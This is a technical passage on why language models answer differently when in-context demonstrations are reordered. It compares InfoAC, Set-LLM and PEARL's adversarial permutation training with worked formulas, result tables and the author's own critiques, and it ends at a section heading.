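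When the passage comes last, the causal mask stops the options from attending to it. To test whether this matters, Ok and Lee put the passage first but blocked attention from the options to the passage. Accuracy fell to 42.5%, well below the 54.5% for the passage-last prompt, which lacks the same connection. Some of the drop therefore probably comes from running the model in a state it was never trained for. In a more informative reverse experiment, they ran the passage-last prompt but replaced the options' representations in the later half of the network with those from the passage-first prompt. This raised accuracy by 6.0 points and closed about 40% of the gap between the two prompts.

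The gap was also small in models without a causal mask. It was 2.3 points for the Flan-T5 family and near zero for Dream, a 7-billion-parameter model that generates text by gradually filling in masked words. FalconMamba-7B, which has no attention layers but still processes text from left to right, had a gap of 18.5 points.

These results show that a representation computed too early can harm the answer. We can't infer from them how much this matters for demonstrations, because a demonstration makes sense alone, whereas options are hard to judge without the passage.

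Position encodings may also make models sensitive to the order of demonstrations. *Positional Information Matters for Invariant In-Context Learning* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2023) studied small transformers that learn linear regression from examples in the prompt. Giving every demonstration the same position signal restored order invariance and improved accuracy when the test data differed from the training data.

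### InfoAC: pulling representations together

Xiang and colleagues kept the causal mask because they expected that removing it would require a lot of retraining. Their method, Information-Augmented and Consistency-Enhanced fine-tuning (InfoAC), trains the model to produce similar representations in every position.

Each training batch contains ten demonstrations and one question, written out in eight orders that each start with a different demonstration. A frozen copy of the original model, the reference model, receives each order in reverse. If the model in training gets A B C, the reference model gets C B A, so its representation of A can include information from both B and C. That representation is the training target for A in every position.

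The loss compares directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. For token t of a demonstration, let h_t be its current representation, r_t its target, and q_t a copy of h_t that the software treats as a constant. The contrastive loss is

$$L_{cl} = -\log \sum_{t} \frac{e^{\cos(h_t, r_t)}}{e^{\cos(h_t, r_t)} + e^{\cos(h_t, q_t)}}$$

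The sum covers the tokens of the eight demonstrations that have targets, in all eight prompts. The published formula also divides each exponential by a temperature, which cancels out.

Contrastive losses normally pull a representation towards one vector and push it away from another. Here q_t is meant to push a token away from its old representation. But q_t equals h_t, so their similarity is already at its maximum of 1 and its gradient is zero. As written, the loss therefore only pulls the token towards its target. For a single token, the loss falls from 0.94 to 0.69 as the similarity to the target rises from 0.55 to 1.

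A second loss acts on the last token of the prompt, from which the model predicts its answer. If z_i is that token's representation in order i and z̄ is the average over the m = 8 orders, the consistency loss is

$$L_{con} = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \left(1 - \cos(z_i, \bar z)\right) \qquad\qquad L = L_{cl} + \lambda L_{con}$$

with λ = 1. Neither loss uses the right answer to the question, so the method doesn't need labels beyond those in the demonstrations. This also means that agreement on a wrong answer satisfies the consistency loss as well as agreement on a right one.

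With the mask in place, the representation of A in the first slot depends only on A, the instruction and the weights, so it can't contain anything specific to B or C. Xiang and colleagues' claim that the contrastive loss lets a token access later text despite the mask therefore can't be literally true. At most, the representation can match the average of A's targets over many sets of other demonstrations. That average may reflect what all prompts for a task have in common, such as the set of labels. In later slots, where A's representation can depend on other demonstrations, training may also teach the model to rely less on their order.

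This interpretation fits one result from Xiang and colleagues. After training on one pool of 100 demonstrations, the 7-billion-parameter Llama was just as steady with demonstrations from a different pool for the same task. They didn't test models on tasks other than the ones they were trained on.

### What InfoAC changed

The table shows results for the 7-billion-parameter Llama with ten demonstrations. In QQP, the model judges whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing. In one of the two number tasks it gives the next term of a sequence, and in the other it rounds a decimal. The last two columns are calculated as in the earlier table.

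| Task | Vote right: before, after | Of these, wrong in some order: before | Contrastive loss only | Both losses | Right in all 20: before | Right in all 20: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-5 | 50.1%, 51.8% | 56.6% | 27.1% | 15.9% | 22% | 44% |
| SST-2 | 93.4%, 94.4% | 8.1% | 3.6% | 2.4% | 86% | 92% |
| QQP | 66.5%, 69.7% | 74.9% | 37.1% | 9.5% | 17% | 63% |
| Next term | 24.6%, 25.7% | 37.9% | 19.9% | 17.4% | 15% | 21% |
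| Rounding | 20.5%, 20.8% | 35.3% | 13.9% | 9.9% | 13% | 19% |

On SST-5, the share of reviews that the model gets right in all 20 orders doubles, and the accuracy of the vote rises slightly. Even when the vote is correct, the model may answer wrongly in at least one order. Averaged over four models and five tasks, the contrastive loss lowers the share of correct votes where this happens by 19 percentage points, and the consistency loss lowers it by another 8.

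The result on QQP needs more caution, because part of the trained Llama's steadiness could come from favouring one label. About 63% of the question pairs in QQP are not duplicates, so a model that always answered "not duplicate" would be perfectly steady and about 63% accurate. The trained Llama is only somewhat more accurate than that. Adding the consistency loss also lowered the accuracy of the vote on QQP by 0.5 to 3 points for all four models.

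Choosing better demonstrations didn't help in the same way. When Xiang and colleagues picked the ten demonstrations most similar to each test review, Llama's votes became slightly more accurate, but for 58.1% of the correct votes, at least one order still led the model to a different answer.

InfoAC becomes less effective when prompts are longer than those used in training. On SST-5, it lowers the share of correct votes that at least one ordering contradicts from 56.6% to 15.9% with ten demonstrations, but only from 64.3% to 38.5% with 50. A demonstration in position 50 draws on 49 others, a case the training doesn't cover. InfoAC remains effective with shorter prompts, lowering the share from 55.6% to 15.5% with four demonstrations.

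All five tasks have definite answers, and Xiang and colleagues leave open whether InfoAC works for summaries or code. They also didn't compare it with ordinary fine-tuning on shuffled prompts, so it's unclear how much of the benefit comes from aligning representations and how much from further training on the task. *PEARL* later included InfoAC among its baselines.

### Set-LLM: building order invariance into the network

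*Set-LLM* (Egressy and Stühmer, 2025) removes the causal mask from the prompt and changes the position signals so that the network has no information about the order of items in a set. The experiments use the answer options of multiple-choice questions as the items, but the method could treat demonstrations the same way.

Set-LLM numbers the tokens of every demonstration from the same starting position. Suppose a prompt has a ten-token instruction, in positions 0 to 9, followed by demonstrations of eight, six and seven tokens. All three demonstrations start at position 10. The new question starts at position 31 because the demonstrations total 21 tokens. Reordering the demonstrations doesn't change any of these positions.

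Shared positions cause a problem if all tokens can attend to one another. Suppose two reviews are equally long, one labelled "Positive" and the other "Negative". Both labels then have the same position number, and swapping them produces the same collection of tokens and positions, so the network cannot distinguish which label belongs to which review. Set-LLM prevents this with a mask that stops tokens in different items of the same set from attending to each other. "Positive" can then attend to its own review but not to the other. The mask allows all other attention within the prompt, in both directions.

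The proof of invariance follows the tokens through one attention layer. Let X hold one row per token, with its position signal included, and let P be the permutation matrix that moves the tokens when the items change order. Z is the table of raw attention scores, M the mask, A the attention weights that result from them, and W_V a matrix of learned weights. With tildes for the values after reordering,

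$$\tilde X = PX \qquad \tilde Z = PZP^\top \qquad \tilde M = PMP^\top \qquad \tilde A = PAP^\top$$

The first equation holds because each token keeps its position number when its item moves. The scores then move with the tokens. The mask moves with them too, because two tokens belong to the same item after the move exactly when they did before. Since P^⊤P is the identity matrix, the output of the layer is

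$$\tilde A \tilde X W_V = PAP^\top P X W_V = P(AXW_V)$$

Layer after layer, every token therefore gets the same representation as before, in a different row. The tokens after the set don't move, so the model's output doesn't change. The third equation doesn't hold with a causal mask, because the mask depends on position and doesn't move with the tokens.

### Accuracy under random and adversarial orders

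Existing models can't use the new mask and positions without further training. Egressy and Stühmer adapted five models with LoRA, first on about 10,000 general instructions and then on each benchmark separately. They trained unmodified versions on the same data for comparison. The table shows accuracy on two benchmarks. ARC-Challenge has school science questions, most with four options, and PIQA has two-option questions about everyday physical tasks. Random-order accuracy is the average over all orders of the options. Adversarial-order accuracy is the share of questions the model answers correctly in every order.

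| Base model | ARC: unmodified, random | ARC: unmodified, adversarial | ARC: Set-LLM, any order | PIQA: unmodified, random | PIQA: unmodified, adversarial | PIQA: Set-LLM, any order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 56.3 | 26.9 | 65.0 | 84.0 | 77.3 | 85.8 |
| Gemma 7B | 83.5 | 64.3 | 83.5 | 92.8 | 89.5 | 93.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 53.6 | 21.9 | 59.3 | 79.6 | 71.3 | 81.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 74.2 | 53.1 | 75.9 | 86.9 | 81.7 | 88.4 |
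| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.0 | 64.5 | 84.1 | 90.8 | 86.3 | 91.6 |

Set-LLM has only one score per benchmark because the theorem guarantees that order can't change its answers. The remaining question is whether the modification reduces accuracy, and it mostly doesn't. Across five models and four benchmarks, Set-LLM beat the unmodified model's random-order accuracy in 18 of 20 cases. The unmodified models' accuracy drops more under adversarial ordering on ARC partly because there are more orders to try, since four options can be arranged in 24 ways and two options in only two.

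Set-LLM, run once per question, also beat a majority vote over the unmodified model's answers in 16 of 20 cases. Evaluating Gemma 2B on ARC took 365 seconds with Set-LLM and 8,621 seconds with the vote.

Egressy and Stühmer also tested the changes separately, which shows how much the causal mask contributes. The table gives results for Gemma 2B on ARC, and every row uses the same two stages of training.

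| Attention within the prompt | Position signals | Random order | Adversarial order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | Ordinary | 56.3 | 26.9 |
| Causal | None | 37.0 | 14.7 |
| Open in both directions | Ordinary | 61.3 | 34.5 |
| Open in both directions | Shared starting positions | 56.5 | 56.5 |
| Open, except between options | Shared starting positions | 65.0 | 65.0 |

Removing only the causal mask raises accuracy by five points but leaves the model nearly as sensitive to order. The gap between random and adversarial order shrinks from 29 points to 27. Removing only the position signals also leaves the model sensitive to order, because the causal mask still makes the amount of text each token can attend to depend on its position. A developer who wants exact invariance therefore has to remove both.

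This weakens the claim that Flan-T5 is steadier than Llama because it lacks a causal mask. The evidence isn't decisive, since answer options differ from demonstrations and a short adaptation may not undo what Gemma learned with a causal mask. But if the mask were the main cause of order sensitivity, we would expect removing it to reduce the gap by much more than two points.

### When demonstrations can't attend to one another

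Demonstrations sometimes depend on each other, whereas answer options rarely do, apart from ones like "none of the above". For example, the review "Great cast, weak script" might be labeled "Negative" and "Weak script, great cast" labeled "Positive". Together they suggest that the final phrase determines the label, which neither shows alone. In a causal model, the later example's representation can already reflect this contrast. If the demonstrations can't attend to one another, the network has to make the comparison elsewhere.

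Set-LLM still provides an indirect route between demonstrations, because they could attend to the new question and the question could attend to them. For example, the question's tokens could pick up information from the first review in one layer, and the second review could draw on those tokens in the next. But all of this information would have to pass through the representation of the question, which the network also needs for other purposes.

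In the experiments on answer options, the version of Gemma 2B that blocks direct attention between items scored 2 to 9 points higher on the four benchmarks than the version with shared positions and open attention. However, the open version also confuses tokens that have the same position number, so the comparison can't show whether direct attention between items would be useful without that confusion.

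Blocking attention between demonstrations can also save computation. *Scaling In-Context Demonstrations with Structured Attention* (2023) proposed an earlier design for few-shot prompts that aimed for both order invariance and computation that grows only linearly with the number of demonstrations. Ten demonstrations of 100 tokens each have 1,000,000 pairs of tokens if every token can attend to all the others and itself, but only 100,000 if attention stays within each demonstration.

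### Whether a causal transformer can sort its demonstrations

A causal model could also become order-invariant by internally rearranging its demonstrations into a standard order before using them. Alur, Hays and colleagues (2025) studied a simplified version of this task in *The Impossibility of Inverse Permutation Learning in Transformer Models*. The model receives a shuffled list and the permutation that shuffled it, and has to restore the original list. This should be easier than sorting real demonstrations, because the model doesn't have to work out where each item begins or where it should go.

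They prove that no causal transformer can do this in general, whatever its weights or number of layers. For every permutation that changes the order, the model fails to restore at least one list, whether the list comes before or after the description. More training data wouldn't help, because the result concerns what the network can represent.

The proof relies on the fact that information can't move to an earlier position. Suppose the description comes first and the shuffled list is C A B. To restore A B C in the same three slots, the network would have to write A in slot 1, where only C is available. It could write A in slot 2 and B in slot 3, but there is no fourth slot for C.

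Alur and colleagues give two ways around this, each needing only two layers. The first removes the causal mask, so A can move straight to slot 1. The second keeps the mask and adds blank tokens after the list. With three blanks after C A B, every blank can attend to the whole list, so they can copy A, B and C in that order.

In an experiment with lists of ten items, each a string of ten random zeros and ones, the model with a causal mask had a squared error of 2.5, the same as random guessing, while the model without the mask had an error of 0.00015. The theorem does not require the masked model to fail this completely. In a random permutation of ten items, 55% of the items stand at or before the slot they belong in, so a causal model could restore those if it wrote its output over the shuffled list. An error no better than guessing suggests that the experiment instead read the output from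 slots before the list, which the mask stops from receiving any information about the list.

The transformer in the theorem is much simpler than a real language model. It has attention layers but not the feed-forward layers that usually come between them, and each layer appends its output to its input instead of adding the two. Alur and colleagues note that appending doesn't change what the network can express. The theorem should also hold with feed-forward layers, because they process each position separately and the proof uses only the flow of information through the mask.

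Causal models can still be order-invariant. Restoring a standard order is sufficient for invariance, as Alur and colleagues acknowledge, but it isn't necessary. Suppose the answer depends only on how many demonstrations have the label "Positive". A causal transformer with suitable weights can compute a signal at each label token that doesn't depend on the token's position, then average these signals at the last token of the prompt. The average is the same in every order.

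The theorem also covers only inputs made up of the list and the description of its permutation. In a few-shot prompt, the new question follows the demonstrations, and its tokens can attend to all of them. These tokens could partly replace the blanks, although they also have to represent the question. A model that writes out its reasoning before answering adds more tokens. This may be why step-by-step reasoning reduced the effect of passage position in Ok and Lee's experiments, from 14.7 to 7.5 points for the open models and from 11.8 to 2.0 for Gemini 3 Flash. But extra tokens don't guarantee invariance, because a model has to learn to use them this way.

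### A trained tendency or a guarantee

Set-LLM guarantees that the model gives the same answer in every order, apart from rounding errors, whereas InfoAC only makes this more likely. The difference matters most when an attacker is searching for an order that makes the model answer wrongly. Xiang and colleagues tested 20 random orders per item, out of 3,628,800 possible orders of ten demonstrations. If the model answers an item correctly in all 20, up to 14% of that item's orders, or about 500,000, could still produce a wrong answer, at the 95% confidence level.

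InfoAC and Set-LLM take a similar amount of time to train. Most InfoAC runs finished within four hours on A100 GPUs. For Gemma 7B, the two stages of Set-LLM training took about five hours on one H200, almost exactly as long as the same training without the modifications. Both methods used small, task-specific datasets, and a developer who wanted a general-purpose model would need to train on far more data.

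After training, an InfoAC model accepts an ordinary prompt, while Set-LLM, like alphabetical sorting, needs software to mark each item and identify when order doesn't matter. If the software wrongly treats the steps of a recipe as a set, the model loses their order completely. Sorting also guarantees invariance, without retraining, so the case for Set-LLM depends on it being more accurate than a causal model given one fixed order. On answer options, Set-LLM usually beat the causal model's average accuracy across orders by one to three points, and by more for the smallest models on ARC.

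Set-LLM also prevents a common way of saving computation. A service that puts the same demonstrations before every question can normally process them once and reuse the stored results, because under a causal mask those results don't depend on the question. In Set-LLM the demonstrations would attend to the question, so the software would have to process them again each time. A stricter mask that blocked this attention would avoid the reprocessing, but it would also close the indirect route between demonstrations.

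The guarantee holds fully only with exact arithmetic. Computers round after each operation, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of its terms. In bfloat16, the format in which Egressy and Stühmer trained their models, 256 + 1 rounds to 256. Adding another 1 gives 256 again, whereas 256 + (1 + 1) gives 258. Reordering the options makes the model add terms in a different order, and the small differences build up from layer to layer. With 32-bit numbers, Egressy and Stühmer saw no inconsistent answers, but this format doubles the memory needed for the weights, from 16 to 32 gigabytes for a model with 8 billion of them. Sorting the demonstrations before they reach the model avoids the problem, because the model then receives the same input every time.

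InfoAC doesn't need special software or higher precision, but its protection depends on which orders come up in training. It trains on 8,000 prompts in random orders. If one order in a thousand is harmful, only about eight of those prompts would have a harmful order, and they would count for more in the losses only through the larger disagreement they cause.

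## Training against the worst order

InfoAC and training on shuffled copies use random orders, so they seldom show the model a harmful order if such orders are rare. PEARL, which Chen and colleagues built around their permutation-proposal network (P-Net), searches for a harmful order of the demonstrations in each training item and trains the model on that order. It is based on distributionally robust optimization (DRO), which minimizes the loss under the worst distribution in a given set instead of the average loss on the training data.

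### Planning for the worst distribution

DRO began with business decisions. In the newsvendor problem, a seller has to decide how many newspapers to buy before knowing the day's demand, and loses money on unsold papers and missed sales. As *A generalized moment approach to sharp bounds for conditional expectations* (2024) recounts, Herbert Scarf assumed that the seller knows only the mean and variance of demand, and chose the quantity that minimizes the seller's cost under the worst distribution with that mean and variance. The set of distributions that a decision has to withstand is called the ambiguity set, which the survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) defines as a family of probability distributions over the same space of outcomes.

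Ben-Tal, den Hertog and colleagues (2011), in *Robust Solutions of Optimization Problems Affected by Uncertain Probabilities*, built ambiguity sets from past observations. One of their sets contains every list of probabilities p that satisfies

$$\sum_i \frac{(p_i-q_i)^2}{q_i} \le \frac{c}{N}$$

where q_i is the observed frequency of outcome i, N is the number of observations, and c depends on the number of outcomes and the desired level of confidence. With two outcomes and 95% confidence, c is 3.84. If demand was high on 50 of 100 days, the set lets the probability of high demand range from about 40% to 60%. After 400 days with the same frequencies, the range shrinks to 45% to 55%.

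Ben-Tal and colleagues want such a set to fit the available data, have a statistical meaning, and leave a problem that a computer can solve in reasonable time. A set of demonstration orders doesn't meet the first two requirements in their sense, because no one can tell from training data which orders future users will choose. The set includes every order because of a prior belief that order shouldn't matter. The third requirement is also a problem, because n demonstrations have n! possible orders.

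### Groups chosen in advance

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, also used prior knowledge to choose the set. They divided training data into groups in which they expected a misleading cue to fail. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the model had to tell blond hair from dark, and blond men made up only 1,387 of 162,770 training images. Ordinary training reached 94.8% accuracy on average but 41.1% on the worst of the four groups. Group DRO instead minimizes

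$$R(\theta) = \max_{g}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_g}[\ell(\theta; x,y)]$$

where P_g is the distribution of images in group g. Formally, the ambiguity set contains every mixture of the groups. The loss under a mixture is a weighted average of the group losses, and a weighted average can't exceed its largest member, so the worst mixture always consists of a single group.

On CelebA, group DRO at first scored 41.1% on the worst group, the same as ordinary training, because both methods fitted the training images almost perfectly. When every training loss is close to zero, the highest loss is no more informative than the average. Group DRO helped only when Sagawa and colleagues stopped training early or strongly penalized large weights. With early stopping, group DRO reached 88.3% accuracy on the worst group and 91.8% on average, compared with 25.0% and 94.6% for ordinary training. PEARL could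 have the same problem if the language model memorized its training answers in every order.

Giving rare groups more weight from the start is simpler, but it doesn't always work. On MultiNLI, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, sampling every group equally gave a worst-group accuracy of 64.8%, compared with 66.4% for ordinary training and 77.7% for group DRO. Sagawa and colleagues also construct a case with two data points and one adjustable parameter in which the best compromise has a worst loss of 0.6, but training with any fixed weights on the two points ends with a worst loss of 1.0. This can happen only when the loss is non-convex (not shaped like a single bowl), as it is for neural networks. For demonstrations, it suggests that a developer can't just collect some harmful orders once and train on them, but has to change the choice of orders as the model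 changes.

### The mean and the maximum over six orders

The table gives invented losses for two models on one item with three demonstrations.

| Order | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A B C | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| A C B | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| B A C | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| B C A | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| C A B | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| C B A | 1.9 | 0.6 |
| Mean | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Maximum | 1.9 | 0.6 |

Model 1 has the lower average loss, but model 2 has the lower worst-order loss. In the order C B A, model 1 gives the right answer a probability of 15%, while model 2 gives it at least 55% in every order. If there are two possible labels, model 2 is right in all six orders and model 1 is right in five.

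A drawback of minimizing the maximum is that lowering the loss in any order except the worst doesn't improve the score. Model 2's losses in the first five orders could rise to 0.6 without changing its score. In training, the whole update for an item comes from one order until another order becomes worse.

### PEARL's objective

Chen and colleagues replace the groups with orders. Their objective is

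$$\min_\theta\; \sup_{Q\in\mathcal{Q}}\; \mathbb{E}_{Q}\left[\ell(\theta;p,x,y)\right]$$

and their ambiguity set is

$$\mathcal{Q} = \left\{ \sum_{\Pi\in\mathbb{P}} q_\Pi Q_\Pi \;\middle|\; q\in\Delta_{|\mathbb{P}|-1} \right\}, \qquad Q_\Pi = \left\{ (\Pi\cdot p,\,x,\,y) \;\middle|\; (p,x,y)\sim\hat P \right\}$$

As in ordinary training, θ stands for the model's weights, p for a list of demonstrations, x for the new input, y for its right answer, ℓ for the loss and P̂ for the training data. The other symbols are:

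- Π is a permutation matrix, and Π·p is the list of demonstrations after Π has rearranged it.
- ℙ is the set of all n! permutation matrices.
- Q_Π is the training data after Π has rearranged every prompt.
- q is a list of n! weights, one per permutation. Membership of Δ, the probability simplex, means that the weights are non-negative and sum to one.
- 𝒬 is the set of all mixtures of the rearranged data sets.
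- sup, the supremum, is the highest loss that any mixture in 𝒬 can produce.

The objective therefore asks for the weights θ that make this highest loss as low as possible.

### One permutation for the whole data set

The following derivation is this reference's own. It shows that the published formula describes a much weaker adversary than the one PEARL trains against.

Let L_Π(θ) be the average loss over the whole training set after Π has rearranged every prompt. Under a mixture with weights q, the loss is the weighted average of these terms. As in group DRO, this can't exceed the largest of them, so

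$$\sup_{Q\in\mathcal{Q}} \mathbb{E}_{Q}[\ell] = \max_{\Pi\in\mathbb{P}} L_\Pi(\theta)$$

The adversary in the formula picks one permutation, such as moving the third demonstration to the front, and applies it to every item. The same permutation may hurt performance on one item and improve it on another.

Now suppose that the training data list each item's demonstrations in random order. A fixed rearrangement of a random list is again a random list, just as cutting a well-shuffled deck leaves it well shuffled. Each Q_Π is then the same distribution, every L_Π(θ) is equal, and

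$$\max_{\Pi} L_\Pi(\theta) = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\Pi} L_\Pi(\theta) = L_{avg}(\theta)$$

This is the average loss over orders, which ordinary training on shuffled prompts already minimizes. The objective would differ from this average if the prompts followed a pattern, such as always listing positive reviews first, because reversing every prompt would then produce a different data set.

In a finite data set, the rearranged versions also differ a little by chance. Suppose the losses on one item vary across orders with a standard deviation of σ. The average loss over 1,950 items, the size of PEARL's training set, then has a standard deviation of only σ/44. Five demonstrations can be arranged in 120 orders. If the losses follow a normal curve, the highest of 120 such averages should be about 0.06σ above the mean, while the highest of 120 losses on a single item should be about 2.6σ above.

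Chen and colleagues met the condition exactly in one experiment, where they trained a small transformer from scratch to infer linear functions from examples. They drew the examples in each prompt independently, so no fixed permutation could be harder than another, apart from chance differences. PEARL still beat its baseline, so the published objective can't account for the improvement.

The P-Net reads each item's demonstrations, question and answer before it proposes an order, so it can choose differently for every item. The objective it approximates is

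$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(p,x,y)\sim\hat P}\left[\max_{\Pi\in\mathbb{P}} \ell(\theta;\Pi\cdot p,x,y)\right]$$

The maximum is now inside the average, so the adversary chooses an order for each item separately. This value is never lower than the published one, because the adversary can still choose the same order for every item. The best model can differ between the two objectives, as these losses show for two items with two demonstrations each.

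| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1, listed order | 0.2 | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| Model 1, swapped order | 1.8 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Model 2, either order | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

Model 1 scores better under the published objective, because its average loss is 1.0 in both orders. Model 2 scores better under the per-item objective, because model 1 has a loss of 1.8 on each item's worst order. Model 1 is very sensitive to order, but averaging over items first hides this. Whole-test and per-item worst scores differ for the same reason.

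PEARL is still DRO if we enlarge its ambiguity set to include every distribution we can get by choosing an order separately for each item. Many other forms of adversarial training also alter each item separately. *Wasserstein distributional adversarial training for deep neural networks* (2025) cites a 2017 result by Staib and Jegelka that such training is a special case of DRO. So the error is in the definition of the set, and the training procedure doesn't need to change.

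The correction changes what the P-Net has to achieve. A P-Net that ignored the items and always drew its permutations from the same distribution would match the adversary in the published formula. On randomly ordered data, training against such a P-Net would be the same as shuffling.

### The training loop

Group DRO keeps one weight for each group and raises it when that group's loss is high. A per-item version for orders would need a weight for every combination of item and order. With 1,950 items, that is 234,000 weights for five demonstrations and about 7 billion for ten. Training the P-Net avoids storing these weights, because what it learns from one item can help it find a bad order for another.

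If φ stands for the P-Net's weights, the two networks play the game

$$\min_\theta \max_\phi \left( L_{lm}(\phi;\theta) - \beta L_{ent}(\phi) \right)$$

L_lm is the language model's loss under the P-Net's orders, L_ent is the entropy of the P-Net's matrices, and β sets how heavily entropy counts against the P-Net. Training repeats these steps:

1. The software draws an item (p, x, y) from the training data. In practice it draws a batch of 16.
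2. The P-Net reads the item and proposes an order, in the form of a matrix Π that is close to a permutation matrix.
3. The software applies Π to the embeddings of the demonstrations, runs the language model, and measures its loss on the right answer. It also computes the entropy of Π.
4. The P-Net's weights change so as to raise L_lm − βL_ent, while the language model's weights stay fixed.
5. After m rounds of steps 1 to 4, the language model's weights change once, so as to lower L_lm. The entropy term plays no part in this step, because it doesn't depend on θ.

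After training, the developer discards the P-Net and keeps the language model, which takes ordinary prompts and needs no extra computation to answer them.

The number of inner rounds, m, controls how well the P-Net can keep up with the language model. Chen and colleagues don't give its value. They train for 246 steps of 16 items, or 3,936 items in total, which is almost exactly two passes through the training set. This would fit m = 1, with both networks learning from the same batch, or a larger m if the 246 steps count only updates to the language model. A larger m would take more compute, since each P-Net update needs a forward and a backward pass through the 8-billion-parameter model.

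In two passes, the language model also trains on each item in at most two of its 120 orders. If a tenth of those orders are harmful, two random shuffles include at least one of them 19% of the time. A good P-Net would supply one in both passes. Finding the worst order by exhaustive search instead would take about 470,000 runs of the model over the two passes. Even with a perfect P-Net, the model never trains on most orders of an item, so any protection against them has to carry over from the orders it trained on.

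### The entropy penalty

β sets how strongly the penalty discourages the P-Net from blending demonstrations. A real order has zero entropy. If two demonstrations each fill half of two slots, the entropy is 2 log 2, or about 1.4. If all five spread evenly over all five slots, it is 5 log 5, or about 8.0. The table multiplies these entropies by the four values of β that Chen and colleagues tried. Each product is how much a blend must add to the language model's loss before it improves the P-Net's objective. This assumes that the software sums the entropy over all entries of the matrix.

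| β | Break-even rise in loss, two demonstrations blended | Break-even rise in loss, all five blended | Size of the P-Net's gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 2.4 | Small |
| 1.0 | 1.4 | 8.0 | Largest |
| 3.0 | 4.2 | 24 | Smaller |
| 10.0 | 14 | 80 | Smaller |

At β = 0.3, a full blend improves the P-Net's objective if it lowers the probability of the correct token from 90% to below about 8%. Replacing the demonstrations with gibberish could plausibly do that. At β = 1.0, the probability would have to fall below about 0.03%. This fits Chen and colleagues' suspicion that the P-Net was overlapping demonstrations at the lowest β.

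The language model's own gradients shrank steadily as β rose, and at 0.3 they barely fell during training. Chen and colleagues concluded that values from 1.0 to 3.0 give the best balance. But they compared the four settings only by gradient size and didn't give worst-order scores for each. A large gradient for the P-Net doesn't prove that it is learning to find harmful orders, because part of that gradient comes from the penalty, which is multiplied by β. The smaller gradients at 3.0 and 10.0 may mean that the penalty quickly forced the matrices close to pure permutations, where small changes in the scores have almost no effect.

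The penalty also conflicts with the outcome that Chen and colleagues hope for, in which the P-Net chooses all orders equally often because the language model handles every order equally well. If order no longer affects the loss, only the penalty influences the P-Net. The penalty rewards sharp matrices, and the P-Net can produce them more reliably by giving one order much higher scores than the rest, so that the random noise it adds to the scores rarely matters. A P-Net that settles on one order per item could therefore reflect success, failure or just the effect of the penalty.

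### The recipe

The training data came from 13 tasks in Super-NaturalInstructions, seven that require writing text and six that require classification or a similar judgement. The 13 tasks include summarizing news, sorting it by topic, answering questions and identifying family relationships in dialogue. Chen and colleagues kept four other tasks, with 100 items each, for testing.

| Setting | Value |
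|---|---|
| Training set | 13 tasks with 150 items each, 1,950 in total |
| Demonstrations per training prompt | 5 |
| Maximum prompt length | 512 tokens |
| Language model | 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, with LoRA at rank 8 |
| P-Net | FLAN-large encoder, with LoRA |
| Training | 2 passes, batches of 16, 246 steps |
| Sinkhorn operator | 80 rounds at temperature 0.1 |
| Gumbel noise | 0.3 |
| Entropy weight β | 1.0 |
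| Learning rate, P-Net | 0.0001 |
| Learning rate, language model | 0.0003 in the text, 0.00003 in the table of settings |
| Hardware | One Nvidia A40 GPU |

The two learning rates for the language model differ by a factor of ten, and the choice could determine which network dominates the training. The AdamW optimizer scales its updates so that the learning rate largely sets how far each weight moves per step. At the higher rate, the language model's weights move about three times as far per step as the P-Net's, and at the lower rate about a third as far. Anyone repeating the experiment should check which value the released code uses.

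The 512-token limit leaves about 85 tokens each for the five demonstrations and the new question. That is enough for a film review, but tasks with longer texts would need a higher limit and more memory.

Chen and colleagues chose their settings by average validation performance. Choosing by worst-order score would make more sense for a method meant to protect against the worst order. Sagawa and colleagues did the equivalent when comparing group DRO with reweighting, stopping training at the point with the highest worst-group accuracy on validation data.

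### A weak adversary

If the P-Net is bad at finding harmful orders, PEARL becomes a form of shuffling with extra computation. A low loss under the P-Net's orders isn't enough to rule this out, because it could mean either that the language model has become robust or that the P-Net failed to find harmful orders.

To tell these apart, a developer can take a small set of validation items and compare three losses: the average over orders, the loss under the P-Net's order, and the worst loss from an exhaustive search. The P-Net's strength is then

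$$s = \frac{L_{P\text{-}Net}-L_{avg}}{L_{worst}-L_{avg}}$$

Suppose the average loss is 0.60 and the worst is 1.60. If the P-Net's orders produce a loss of 1.40, s is 80% and the P-Net is working. If they produce 0.65, s is 5% and its orders are hardly worse than random ones. With five demonstrations, the test takes 12,000 runs for 100 items, or 2,400 for 20. Chen and colleagues report that a P-Net came close to exhaustive search when it attacked Llama 3, but they give no such comparison for the P-Nets they trained alongside a language model. Those P-Nets have a harder task because the language model keeps changing.

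Chen and colleagues also claim that defining the ambiguity set over all orders provides performance guarantees. Such a guarantee would require the training procedure to find the worst order. The loss under a proposed order can't exceed the worst-order loss, so a low training loss doesn't rule out a harmful order that the P-Net missed. The guarantee would also cover only the training items, whereas Set-LLM's covers every input because it follows from the network's structure.

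### Vanishing gradients and blurred orders

The P-Net can also stop learning before it has found any harmful orders. If its matrices are almost pure permutations, the gradients are tiny, and the P-Net keeps proposing the same kind of order whether or not that order does harm. A developer would see small gradients, matrices with entries close to 0 and 1, and a low value of s. If the gradients are small but exhaustive search also finds no harmful orders, the language model has become robust.

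Blurred permutations cause the opposite problem by making the P-Net appear strong when the high loss comes from blended text that no user could send. The language model is then trained to handle these blends rather than real orders. To check for this, the developer can convert each matrix to the nearest real order and run the model again. If the loss falls from 2.0 with the blend to 0.7 with the real order, blending caused most of the apparent damage.

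Blending is harder to define when demonstrations differ in length. If one has 40 tokens and another 60, the method needs a rule for which tokens to average and what to do with the 20 left over. Chen and colleagues don't say how they handle this, or whether they ever train the language model on orders converted to exact permutations.

### No guarantee of convergence

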